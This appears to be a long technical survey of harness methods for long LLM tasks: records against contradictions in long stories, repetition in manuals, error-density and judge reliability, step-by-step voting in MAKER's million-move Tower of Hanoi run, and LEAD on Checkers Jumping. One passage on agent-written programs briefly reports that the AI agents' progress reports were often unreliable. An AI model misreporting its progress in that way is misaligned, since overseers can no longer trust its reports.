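In 10,000-word stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words when it wrote the story in a single call, about as many as when it wrote in chapters with a summary. Splitting the story therefore improved consistency only when the model also had a better record than a summary. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a summary was enough at 10,000 words, and the record helped only in longer stories. The record probably helps because each rewrite of a summary can drop a detail that seems minor but matters ten chapters later, whereas an entry in a list stays until the model changes it.

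Wan and Chen then tested NSTAgent on 20,000-word stories with parts of the system removed. Removing the record raised contradictions from 8.4 to 9.4, even though the model searched earlier chapters much more often. Removing the ability to search and correct earlier chapters raised them to 9.8. The record helped most with the order of events and unfinished plot threads, and searching helped most with details that depend on exact wording. For a 100,000-word story, the full system cost $1.32, about as much as the summary method at $1.39. For a 10,000-word story, it cost $0.17, compared with $0.02 for a single call.

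A badly controlled record can make a document less consistent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConWriter* that Qwen3.5-Plus made 0.17 errors per 10,000 words when it wrote 3,000-word stories in a single call, and 0.85 with DOME. Each method was tested on only 20 stories, so the totals were about one error and six errors, and the difference is suggestive at best. Their own system writes scene by scene, separates facts that must never change from those that develop, and checks each scene before adding it to the record. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the error rate from 1.07 to 0.13 at 3,000 words and from 0.66 to 0.33 at 12,000. Removing the record of developing facts raised the rate at 3,000 words to 0.75, but it also made the stories almost twice as long, so this comparison doesn't isolate the record's effect.

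### Repetition, and how to allocate topics

Two sections repeat each other when both specifications cover the same topic. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a case from a report on investment. One section covered a classic model of share prices, and another the model that replaced it. A 1992 study by Fama and French belonged in both because it is evidence against the first model and the motivation for the second. After the harness had assembled the draft, an editing model called for the detailed account of the study to go in the later section and a brief mention, with a cross-reference, to stay in the earlier one.

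The same thing can happen in the dishwasher manual, and the writer can prevent it in the specifications:

| | Section 7, "Cleaning the filter" | Section 16, "Water left in the tub" |
|---|---|---|
| First specification | Explain how to clean the lower filter and what happens when it blocks. | Explain why water stays in the tub after a wash and how to fix each cause. |
| Text this could produce | "Water in the tub is a sign of a blocked filter. Turn the lower filter to the left, lift it out and rinse it under the tap." | "The usual cause is a blocked filter. Unscrew the lower filter and soak it in warm, soapy water." |
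| Corrected specification | Give the manual's only instructions for removing, cleaning and refitting the lower filter. Leave the causes of standing water to section 16. | List the causes of standing water and how to tell them apart. For a blocked filter, refer to "Cleaning the filter" and don't describe the cleaning. |

Each of the first specifications looks fine on its own, but together they produce the same instructions twice, with conflicting directions for washing the filter. The corrected specifications list what each section must cover and what it must leave out. They also give the cross-reference as a printed heading. In the LongCat report, the final text still referred to "S1.5", an internal label that didn't appear in any heading.

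Some repetition in a manual is deliberate. A reader with water on the kitchen floor will open section 16 first, so the warning to switch off the power has to appear there as well as in the other section that needs it. The writer should put the exact wording in the specifications for both sections, so that the model copies it instead of writing two versions that may differ.

### Contradictions, names, transitions and promises

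Preventing contradictions requires a shared list of facts, like the records the story systems keep. The list has to cover the entire document, because a contradiction often appears far from the original fact. In *Lost in Stories*, contradictions about places typically came 31% of the story's length after the original fact, and confusions of names 23%. In a 40-page manual, those distances would be about 12 and 9 pages, so including only the previous section in the prompt wouldn't prevent such contradictions.

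Names and technical terms need a glossary. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that AI-drafted documents about medicines used both "GIPR agonist" and "GIP receptor analogue" for the same compound. They listed the species in a different order each time and repeated identical lists in consecutive paragraphs. None of these studies tests a glossary by itself. The closest evidence is Chacón Sartori's experiment on code, in which two instances of Claude used compatible data structures once the shared description named one to use.

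Shifts in voice seem to have a different cause from factual errors. In *Lost in Stories*, errors of style and narration had almost no correlation with factual errors, and confusions of perspective came only 4.7% of the story's length after the passage they contradicted. A list of facts would probably not help with shifts in voice. The writer could add a finished page to each request as a sample of the style, but no comparable experiment has tested whether this works.

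Weak transitions come from sections that begin and end as if they were complete documents. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) uses a model to score reports for this fault, marking down "inappropriate concluding statements in non-conclusion sections". *RH-RAG*'s short summary of the previous section is meant to prevent an abrupt start. A specification can also include what comes before and after the section, along with an instruction not to write a conclusion.

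Promises to the reader need a separate list, because a broken promise isn't visible in the section where it was made. If the writer states in section 3 that the manual explains the error codes, they should list that promise with the section that will fulfill it, then cross it off when that section is done. The evidence for keeping a record is strongest for this kind of fault, since unfinished plot threads increased when Wan and Chen removed the record.

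### Revising the assembled draft

A revision pass can fix faults that the specifications missed, but it can also damage good text. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* cites evidence that revising a report to satisfy new feedback can worsen the coverage and citations it already had, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes research agents as unreliable at revising reports over several turns. *CogGen* therefore accepts a change to the whole report only if a reviewing model finds a distinct improvement. The LongCat system limits the damage by having one model read the full draft and write instructions for each section, after which separate calls revise only the sections concerned.

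The LongCat team removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks that check research reports against detailed lists of requirements:

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| Simpler planning | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| One model researches and writes the whole report from the same plan | 45.6 | 78.5 |
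| No editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |

The third row isolates the effect of separate contexts, because it removes them but keeps the detailed specification. Removing them lowered the score by 3.0 points on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other, less than simplifying the planning did. Editing made little difference, partly because most of the benchmarks' requirements concern content. In another experiment, a model compared the unedited drafts with edited ones on a scale where 50 means equally readable. One round of an improved editing procedure scored 50.4, and three rounds scored 54.0.

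Reports written in parts can have excellent content and still read poorly. On the LongCat team's own benchmark, their system and ChatGPT's research tool both scored 87.1 for content, but LongCat scored 53.0 for presentation and ChatGPT 74.6. The two systems also use different models, so splitting may not be the reason for the presentation gap. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describes a design that splits only the research. One call then writes the entire report from the findings, to keep a unified tone and logical flow.

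Splitting the research can improve a report. In *O-Researcher* (2026), GPT-5's overall score rose from 42.9 to 49.6 when it used a workflow that investigates parts of the question in parallel, and much of the gain was in coverage and insight. Better coverage matters less for the manual, because the engineers' notes already contain the facts.

### Measuring coherence

There is no single measure of coherence, so researchers count particular faults. For contradictions, the usual figure is the number of errors $E$ in a text of $W$ words, scaled to 10,000 words:

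$$\text{error density} = \frac{E}{W/10{,}000}$$

A model looks for contradictions and has to quote both passages for each one it reports. Li, Guo and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories in which another model had planted 1,000 errors. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional novelists found 171. A document may therefore still contain contradictions even if such a checker, or a person reading it carefully once, finds none.

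The measure fails on very long texts because the checker reports a smaller share of the errors. When a model read entire stories by an early version of NSTAgent, the error density appeared to drop by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing hadn't improved. Wan and Chen solved this by having the checker read the whole text but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. In a separate test with planted errors, the checker still detected explicit contradictions of facts from much earlier in a 100,000-word text.

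Error densities are useful for comparing methods within one study, but they aren't comparable across studies. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of about 10,000 to 12,000 words in a single call from a short prompt, *ConWriter* measured 1.3 errors per 10,000 words and Wan and Chen measured 6.2, counting each type of error once per story. *ConWriter* used o4-mini to check only five such stories, while Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check 100. The difference in checkers is probably the main reason for the gap.

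Repetition is also hard to see in a single reading of a long report, so in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare paragraphs two at a time. It scored each pair from 0 (highly repetitive) to 4 (no repetition), and the scores were averaged. Google's research tool wrote the longest reports and averaged 3.15, while Perplexity's wrote the shortest and averaged 3.71. The model's scores differed from those of human experts by 0.31 points on average, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 120 reports, so agreement on new reports could be lower.

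An average can hide one serious repetition. The manual's 20 sections form 190 pairs. If sections 7 and 16 repeat each other completely and no other pair overlaps, the average is still 3.98 out of 4. Fan and colleagues also limited each report to 30 pairs to save money, but a random sample of 30 would miss the one bad pair 84% of the time. It is better to compare all the pairs and look at the worst ones. *Nomad* (2026), which uses a similar scale, also tells the model what not to count as repetition, such as a section that extends an earlier one with new information. For a manual, those exceptions should include safety warnings.

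Overall verdicts from model judges are much less reliable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared such verdicts with expert judgments on reports, surveys, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of models and instructions, average accuracy was 56%, where guessing between two texts would score 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%. The order of the texts also affected the verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order in pairs of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%.

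A long text can get a high score from a model judge just by covering many topics. One user asked how to simulate an electric field in a chemistry program when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Still, the judge's accuracy depended more on whether the task had a clear standard than on length, and it didn't fall steadily as texts got longer. Reference answers helped most when the judge could compare a final answer with a correct one.

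These results affect most of the scores for writing systems, including the large advantage that Xiong and colleagues found, although their judge's scores had correlated moderately with human ratings in earlier work. Counts of quoted contradictions are more trustworthy because a person can check each one. The technical writer can likewise ask a model to list every name the manual uses for the lower filter, every water pressure it gives and every promise of a later explanation, each with a quotation and a page number, instead of asking whether the manual is consistent.

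## Checking every step: how voting made a million steps possible

The writer can look for contradictions once the manual is finished, but a harness can also check each step before the next one builds on it. If these checks catch nearly every error, even a very long task becomes feasible. The most extreme example is MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length before it answers.

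### One move per call, at least three votes

Meyerson and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (six take only 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

The strategy in every prompt depended only on the current position and the previous move. If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the smallest, the model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. At step 950,202, for example, disk 2 had just moved, so the model moved disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1. Its reply contained a short analysis, the move and the new position, and took 256 tokens.

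The harness requested at least three replies for every step. Each reply counted as a vote for its move and new position together, and the harness accepted an answer once it led every other by three votes. Three matching replies were therefore enough. If one of the first three disagreed, the leading answer was ahead by one vote and needed at least two more. The first reply used a temperature of zero and the others 0.1, which adds a little randomness. The harness discarded and replaced any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

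Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a random sample of moves. The error rate per move didn't rise with the number of disks, and small models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of OpenAI's models for the whole task. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong both times. This is encouraging for voting, which can only correct an error if most of the other replies don't repeat it.

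In the full run, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes, so almost all of the cost came from the first three rounds. The run would also have been perfect under a simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose each reply is correct with probability $p$, replies are independent, and all wrong replies give the same answer. The last assumption is pessimistic, because the correct answer wins more easily when wrong votes are split among different answers.

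Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer ahead by $k$. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $j+k$ correct ones, and its probability is $p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^j$. Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by $k$, and its probability is $p^{\,j}(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the odds of a correct decision are also $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1, which gives

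$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A task of $s$ single steps succeeds only if every decision is correct, so

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.998$, the model makes one error in 500 moves, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 499. For a task of a million steps, this gives:

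| Required lead $k$ | Wrong decisions | Chance of no error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | About $10^{-869}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Going from $k=2$ to $k=3$ turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, for about one more call per step. To find the lead needed for a chance of success $t$, set $P_{\text{task}} = t$ and solve for $k$:

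$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For large $s$, $t^{-1/s}-1$ is close to $\ln(1/t)/s$, so the required lead grows only with $\ln s$. For a 95% chance of success with $p = 0.998$, a million steps need a lead of 3 and a billion need a lead of 4. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten could do a million steps with a lead of 8, if its errors are independent.

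Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by $2p-1$ on average, so a decision takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. In the example, that is 3.01 votes per step, or about three million calls in total. If one reply costs $c$, the whole task costs about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{2p-1}$$

Because $k$ grows with $\ln s$, the cost grows as $s \ln s$. Going from a million steps to a billion would multiply the cost by about 1,333, with a factor of 1,000 from the extra steps and about 1.33 from the larger lead.

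### Why long answers are hard to vote on

Voting works on single moves because the harness can compare them exactly. If a reply contains $m$ moves, two replies match only if they agree on all $m$. A completely correct reply has probability $p^m$. The most likely wrong reply contains a single error and has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The ratio of these probabilities is the same as for one move, so a lead of $k$ votes is just as convincing, but it takes much longer to build up because only a fraction $p^{m-1}$ of replies matches either candidate. The rest contain different errors and rarely match another reply.

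A reply of $m$ moves also costs $m$ times as much, while the task needs only $s/m$ decisions. These two effects cancel, and the total cost is about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

The cost therefore grows exponentially with the step size. The table shows this for a million steps, $p = 0.998$ and a 95% chance of success:

| Moves per call $m$ | Cost factor $p^{-(m-1)}$ | Required lead $k$ |
|---|---|---|
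| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | About $5 \times 10^8$ | 2 |

When each call covers 1,000 moves, about one reply in seven is completely correct. At 10,000 moves, only one reply in 500 million is, so waiting for two correct replies is impractical. Longer replies also waste more work when they fail. A bad reply about one move wastes a few hundred tokens, while one wrong move in a 10,000-move reply means redoing all 10,000.

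The formula rules out very long steps, but the estimated cost is about a fifth lower with 100 moves per call than with single moves. The smaller lead more than makes up for the extra replies. The estimate makes short steps look cheaper than they are because it leaves out the cost of sending the rules again with every call. It also makes long steps look better than they are because it treats the model as equally accurate throughout a long reply.

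A model can also judge a long answer instead of voting on it, but this is unreliable too. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, gave models worked solutions to maths problems and asked whether each was correct. Even GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading commercial models from late 2025, were right less than 65% of the time. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and proposing a useful repair was harder still. When a harness checks each step as the model writes it, a failed check shows where the new error is.

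### Discarding suspicious replies

Long replies were a sign of confusion in the Hanoi experiment. The error rate was around one in a thousand for shorter replies but jumped to roughly one in ten above about 700 tokens. At step 539,011, the model counted disk 2 as free to move, although it lay under disk 1. It found three legal moves where there should have been only one under the strategy, wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit used for this part of the test.

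Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the overall error rate. The main benefit was that there were fewer moves on which several replies were wrong. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there should have been no more than one or two in the entire puzzle. There were many more when the harness accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both. Bad formatting often came from confused reasoning, so repairing it kept a vote that was more likely than usual to be wrong.

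If a fraction $v$ of replies passes these checks, the number of calls needed rises by a factor of $1/v$. Stricter checks are worthwhile if they make the remaining replies accurate or independent enough to justify the extra calls.

The format check rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. It didn't check whether the move was legal, which would have taken only a few lines of code. For the manual, the harness could reject a section that has no numbered instructions or uses a part name that isn't on the parts list, and request a new version. It's unknown whether such faults also predict errors elsewhere in the section, as bad formatting did in the puzzle.

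### When several replies make the same mistake

The move at step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 13 was alone on peg 1, and peg 2 held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read the list of disks on peg 2 from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

These wrong replies gave the same move, but some listed disk 13 at the bottom of the stack and others at the top. Votes had to match in both the move and the new position, so they counted as two different answers. If the harness had compared only the moves, the combined wrong votes would have been a stronger competitor to the correct answer. The researchers requested more replies after the vote, and the correct answer's lead kept growing. They couldn't find a clear reason why this move was so much harder than the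 rest.

The formulas use a single value of $p$ for every step, so they don't cover steps on which the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. One such step can ruin the whole task, because more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in their checkers puzzle, where voting eventually stopped helping.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest making errors more independent by rewording the prompt, adding noise to it or using different models. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that varying the prompt doesn't raise the limit on what voting can achieve, because the errors remain just as correlated.

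Different models can make the same mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Multiple-choice questions make shared errors more likely because there are only a few wrong options. The vote also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one. The effect would probably be smaller for open answers, but the result shows that adding more models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

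*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering are wrong less often, but that their remaining errors concentrate on the same wrong answer. Voting may therefore catch a smaller share of their errors. The paper also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across 280 combinations of methods, models and datasets, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

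### What the puzzle made easy

The experiment gave the model a plan and a definition of a step. Each step had a single correct answer, and a short list of numbers described the whole state of the task. Few real jobs have all these advantages. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle much faster, without a language model.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle. They say they chose the puzzle to test how many steps a model can execute reliably, separately from whether it can find a plan. This is a fair defence of the test, but it means the million moves are no evidence about planning. The researchers answer the objection that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors by arguing that some safety-critical systems don't, and that a test allowing no errors exposes rare ones that would otherwise go unnoticed.

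They also considered the objection that a million calls create a million chances to fail. They answered that a single long reply also becomes less likely to be correct with every step, and that separate calls at least let the harness correct each step.

A smaller experiment had the model divide up the task itself. Given two numbers to multiply, one call proposed how to split the problem into two simpler problems and combine their results. Other calls voted on the proposals, and the system then treated each smaller problem the same way, up to a fixed depth of five. The system also used voting to choose solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini always got products of two five-digit numbers right, and got 95% of products of two six-digit numbers right. The experiment needed no ready-made plan, but multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to divide it up. Meyerson and colleagues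 call the experiment preliminary. Their employer, Cognizant, was less cautious in its announcement of MAKER, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), which presents the system as a practical path to using language models at the scale of organisations and societies.

### Voting on invoices and contracts

Voting is harder to apply to ordinary business documents, because two correct answers can have different wording. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking invoices, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. It divides each job into small actions and has several models carry out each one. A program then converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. But two instructions that differ in one important word can also look similar, so the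 program may wrongly count them as the same vote.

The system takes five replies for each action, and up to 13 if they disagree. If five independent replies are each wrong 5% of the time, at least three of them will be wrong about 0.12% of the time. Patel and colleagues report an error rate of 0.11% with five replies and 3.4 errors per million with up to 13.

There are good reasons to doubt the second figure. It is exactly the Six Sigma quality standard that gave the system its name, and the researchers report the same figure for all three kinds of work. They also work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. More importantly, the figure doesn't fit well with their own analysis of shared errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of different replies, and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of the vote when errors are independent, they derive the limit

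$$P \leq (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

where $p$ is now the chance that a single reply is wrong. They put $\rho$ at about 0.08 for models from different companies. With $p = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. This is an upper limit, so the real rate could be lower, but the formula can't guarantee anything close to 3.4. Patel and colleagues conclude that the system can tolerate correlations of up to about 0.99. By their own inequality, guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million with 13 replies would require a correlation below 0.0001.

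A model can also criticise each step instead of holding a vote. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system that compares invoices with an expense report in eight steps. The first step took four rounds of criticism to extract missing invoice numbers. The system matched 88.89% of the invoices, and the only unmatched one, for $425, had a payment due in the next period. Those figures imply only nine invoices, so the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about its error rate.

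### Checks that overlap

Votes check each step separately, but a check can also cover several steps at once. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) develop a theory of how such checks work together. They adapt it from the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover data lost in communication. In their model, a task consists of many small claims, each true or false. Some agents assess a single claim, while others check whether a group of claims is correct as a whole. They assume that any agent can fail to answer and any message can get lost, but that no answer is wrong.

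One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 contains a mistake, since it turns $2k + 2j$ into $2(k+j+1)$. The agents assessing steps 1 and 2 confirm them, while those assessing steps 3 and 4 don't answer. Three further agents check groups of steps:

| Steps checked together | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Pass | Step 4 is correct |
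| 1, 2 and 3 | Fail | Steps 1 and 2 are correct, so step 3 must be wrong |
| 2, 3 and 4 | No answer | None |

Checking the group reveals the mistake even though the agent responsible for step 3 never answered. A pass is more informative than a failure because it confirms every step in the group, whereas a failure identifies the wrong step only if all the others are already known to be correct. If the writer checks sections 3, 7 and 16 of the manual together and finds a conflict, they still have to confirm two of the sections before they know which one to correct.

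Small changes to the example make it fail in three ways. If the second check also gives no answer, the mistake goes undetected. If the agent for step 2 doesn't answer either, the failed check doesn't show whether the problem is in step 2 or step 3. And if the result of the check gets lost or arrives in an unusable format, the system has found the mistake but can't act on it. The first failure calls for another check, the second for a different grouping of steps, and the third for a more reliable way to pass on results.

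Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that these kinds of failure can't be combined into a single error rate. In one calculation, with a simpler type of check, they kept the sum of the failure rates constant but changed where the failures happened. Assigning the variable part of the failures to the checks left 14.6% of the claims unresolved, while assigning it to the messages left 33.2% unresolved. The arrangement of the checks also matters. In simulations where many checks formed small loops, up to 4.7 times as many claims remained unresolved as the theory predicted.

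The theory fits MAKER only loosely. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik list MAKER as an application but call the match structural, because MAKER takes repeated votes on one step and doesn't use logical checks across several steps. They also leave out confident wrong answers and errors that several agents share. These errors were the main danger in the Hanoi experiment, so the theory can't explain why MAKER succeeded or predict when voting will fail. It applies best when the check is a program that gives either a correct result or none, such as one that verifies formal proofs.

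Language models can also check ordinary mathematical writing piece by piece, though less reliably than such a program. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent checks a solution part by part and lists possible errors. Another then examines each one separately and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. This division uses the fact that models often find it easier to confirm an error than to locate it. The first agent can report every doubt because the second removes the false alarms.

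Software tests can run automatically, but they may miss the same things the code misses. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), AI agents wrote new versions of standard command-line tools without access to the originals. The agents' tests didn't always cover everything a feature should do, and the agents' progress reports were often unreliable. For the larger programs, the main difficulty was verifying the code rather than writing it. Tests derived from the same specification as the program were weaker evidence than real use. The researchers tested the new version of make, a tool that builds other software, by building existing programs with it. The technical writer can do something similar by giving section 7 to a person who has never seen the dishwasher and asking them to clean the filter.

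## How small the steps should be

The system that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi made one move per model call, the smallest possible step. On another simple puzzle, nearly the same method with the model o4-mini failed every time when the solution was 195 moves long. Small steps make each call easier, but they also leave the model without any surrounding context that could help it notice or repair a mistake.

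### One move per call against longer stretches

The other puzzle is Checkers Jumping, which Pushkin and Abbé used alongside the Tower of Hanoi in March 2026. On a row of $2n+1$ cells, $n$ red checkers start on the left and $n$ blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. Swapping the two colours takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, so 13 checkers of each colour need 195 moves.

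Four reasoning models (o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1) attempted the puzzles in three ways: in one reply, with restarts from the position reached, and with one move per call. Most results are averages over 50 runs.

One move per call generally did best. Restarting also limits the length of the context, but a single call can still cover many moves, so the model's reasoning about early moves remains in its context when it works on later ones. Isolating the steps therefore seems to help more than limiting context length alone, although one move per call does both.

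GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better with restarts on the harder versions. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to positions that are hard to start from but easy to get through for a model that began a few moves earlier. With restarts, a call can begin at an easy position and carry the model past a hard one, whereas one move per call makes the model start from every position, including the hard ones.

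### A few hard steps cause most of the failures

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time with 15 checkers of each colour.

The models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a checker joined a long row of its own colour, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. This kind of mistake is less likely in the Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells as well, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a better format for the state would remove some hard steps without changing the step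 size.

If a step loses a checker, no later step can restore it. The next call continues from the faulty row alone, and nothing in that row shows that a checker is missing.

Voting can lower accuracy on a hard step. Suppose a model always gets 194 of the 195 moves right, but gets the remaining one right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and without voting it solves the puzzle in 40% of runs. If the harness requires a lead of three votes, the wrong answer usually wins on that move, and the success rate drops to about 23%. Suppose instead that the same number of errors is spread evenly over all the moves. The model then succeeds in about 55% of runs without voting and in almost all of them with it. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the person building the harness needs to measure accuracy at each step to tell which case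 applies.

Pushkin and Abbé also tested whether choosing a move or carrying out a given move limited accuracy. They took 32 votes per step from o4-mini on each task separately and on both together. Accuracy on both together was close to accuracy on carrying out a given move, so better choices would have improved it very little.

The hard steps were mostly different for each model, so a harness that uses several models might be able to complete them, although the researchers didn't try this.

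### Looking ahead when the answers disagree

Their remedy, LEAD, uses single moves where the model's answers agree and longer stretches where they don't. For each move, the harness does the following:

1. It requests several independent answers, usually as many as there are checkers of each colour. If they are all the same, it accepts the move.
2. If any answer differs, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves and positions, starting once from the current position and once from the position one move earlier.
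3. A sequence that starts one move earlier has to repeat the move already made. If it doesn't, the harness discards it and requests another.
4. Each sequence counts as one vote for the current move. The harness requests more of them until one answer leads by three votes.

GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour shows why it helps to start a sequence earlier. The model got that move right 50% of the time when the sequence began there, 74% when it began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two moves earlier. In the sequences that began one move earlier, accuracy was about 74% on each of the eight moves, which suggests that the errors came from the first move. The harness already has that move, so it can discard most of the bad sequences.

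This is the reverse of self-conditioning, since a correct beginning makes the rest more likely to be correct. The effect was weaker in o4-mini, whose accuracy usually dropped as it predicted further ahead. Its eight-move sequences did slightly worse than single moves on average. They did better only on the hardest moves, which is a reason to use them only when the answers differ.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved:

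| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | One move with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
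| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle that had 14 or 16 checkers of each colour, but none that had 15 or 17. The outcome depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong, so a longer puzzle isn't always harder. LEAD did worse than voting in one case, Qwen3-235B with 14 checkers, where voting was already enough.

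Combining sequences from two starting positions contributed the most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 0%. The rate fell to 28% when sequences were only just long enough to reach the current move, and to 52% when the harness kept sequences that contradicted the earlier move.

LEAD looks ahead only if at least one answer differs, so it accepts a mistake that every answer shares. This would have happened often in the largest puzzles, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70 for GPT-5.2 on puzzles with 17 checkers and for Qwen3-235B on puzzles with 16. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 answers will all agree on it about 17% of the time, while 70 answers will do so less than 0.1% of the time.

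The method uses many more tokens than voting. On the puzzle with 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens for one solution, compared with 1.5 million with voting and 460,000 with single moves. On the puzzle with 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million tokens with 70 first answers per move, about 21 times as many as with voting.

### A stepwise attempt at Hanoi that failed

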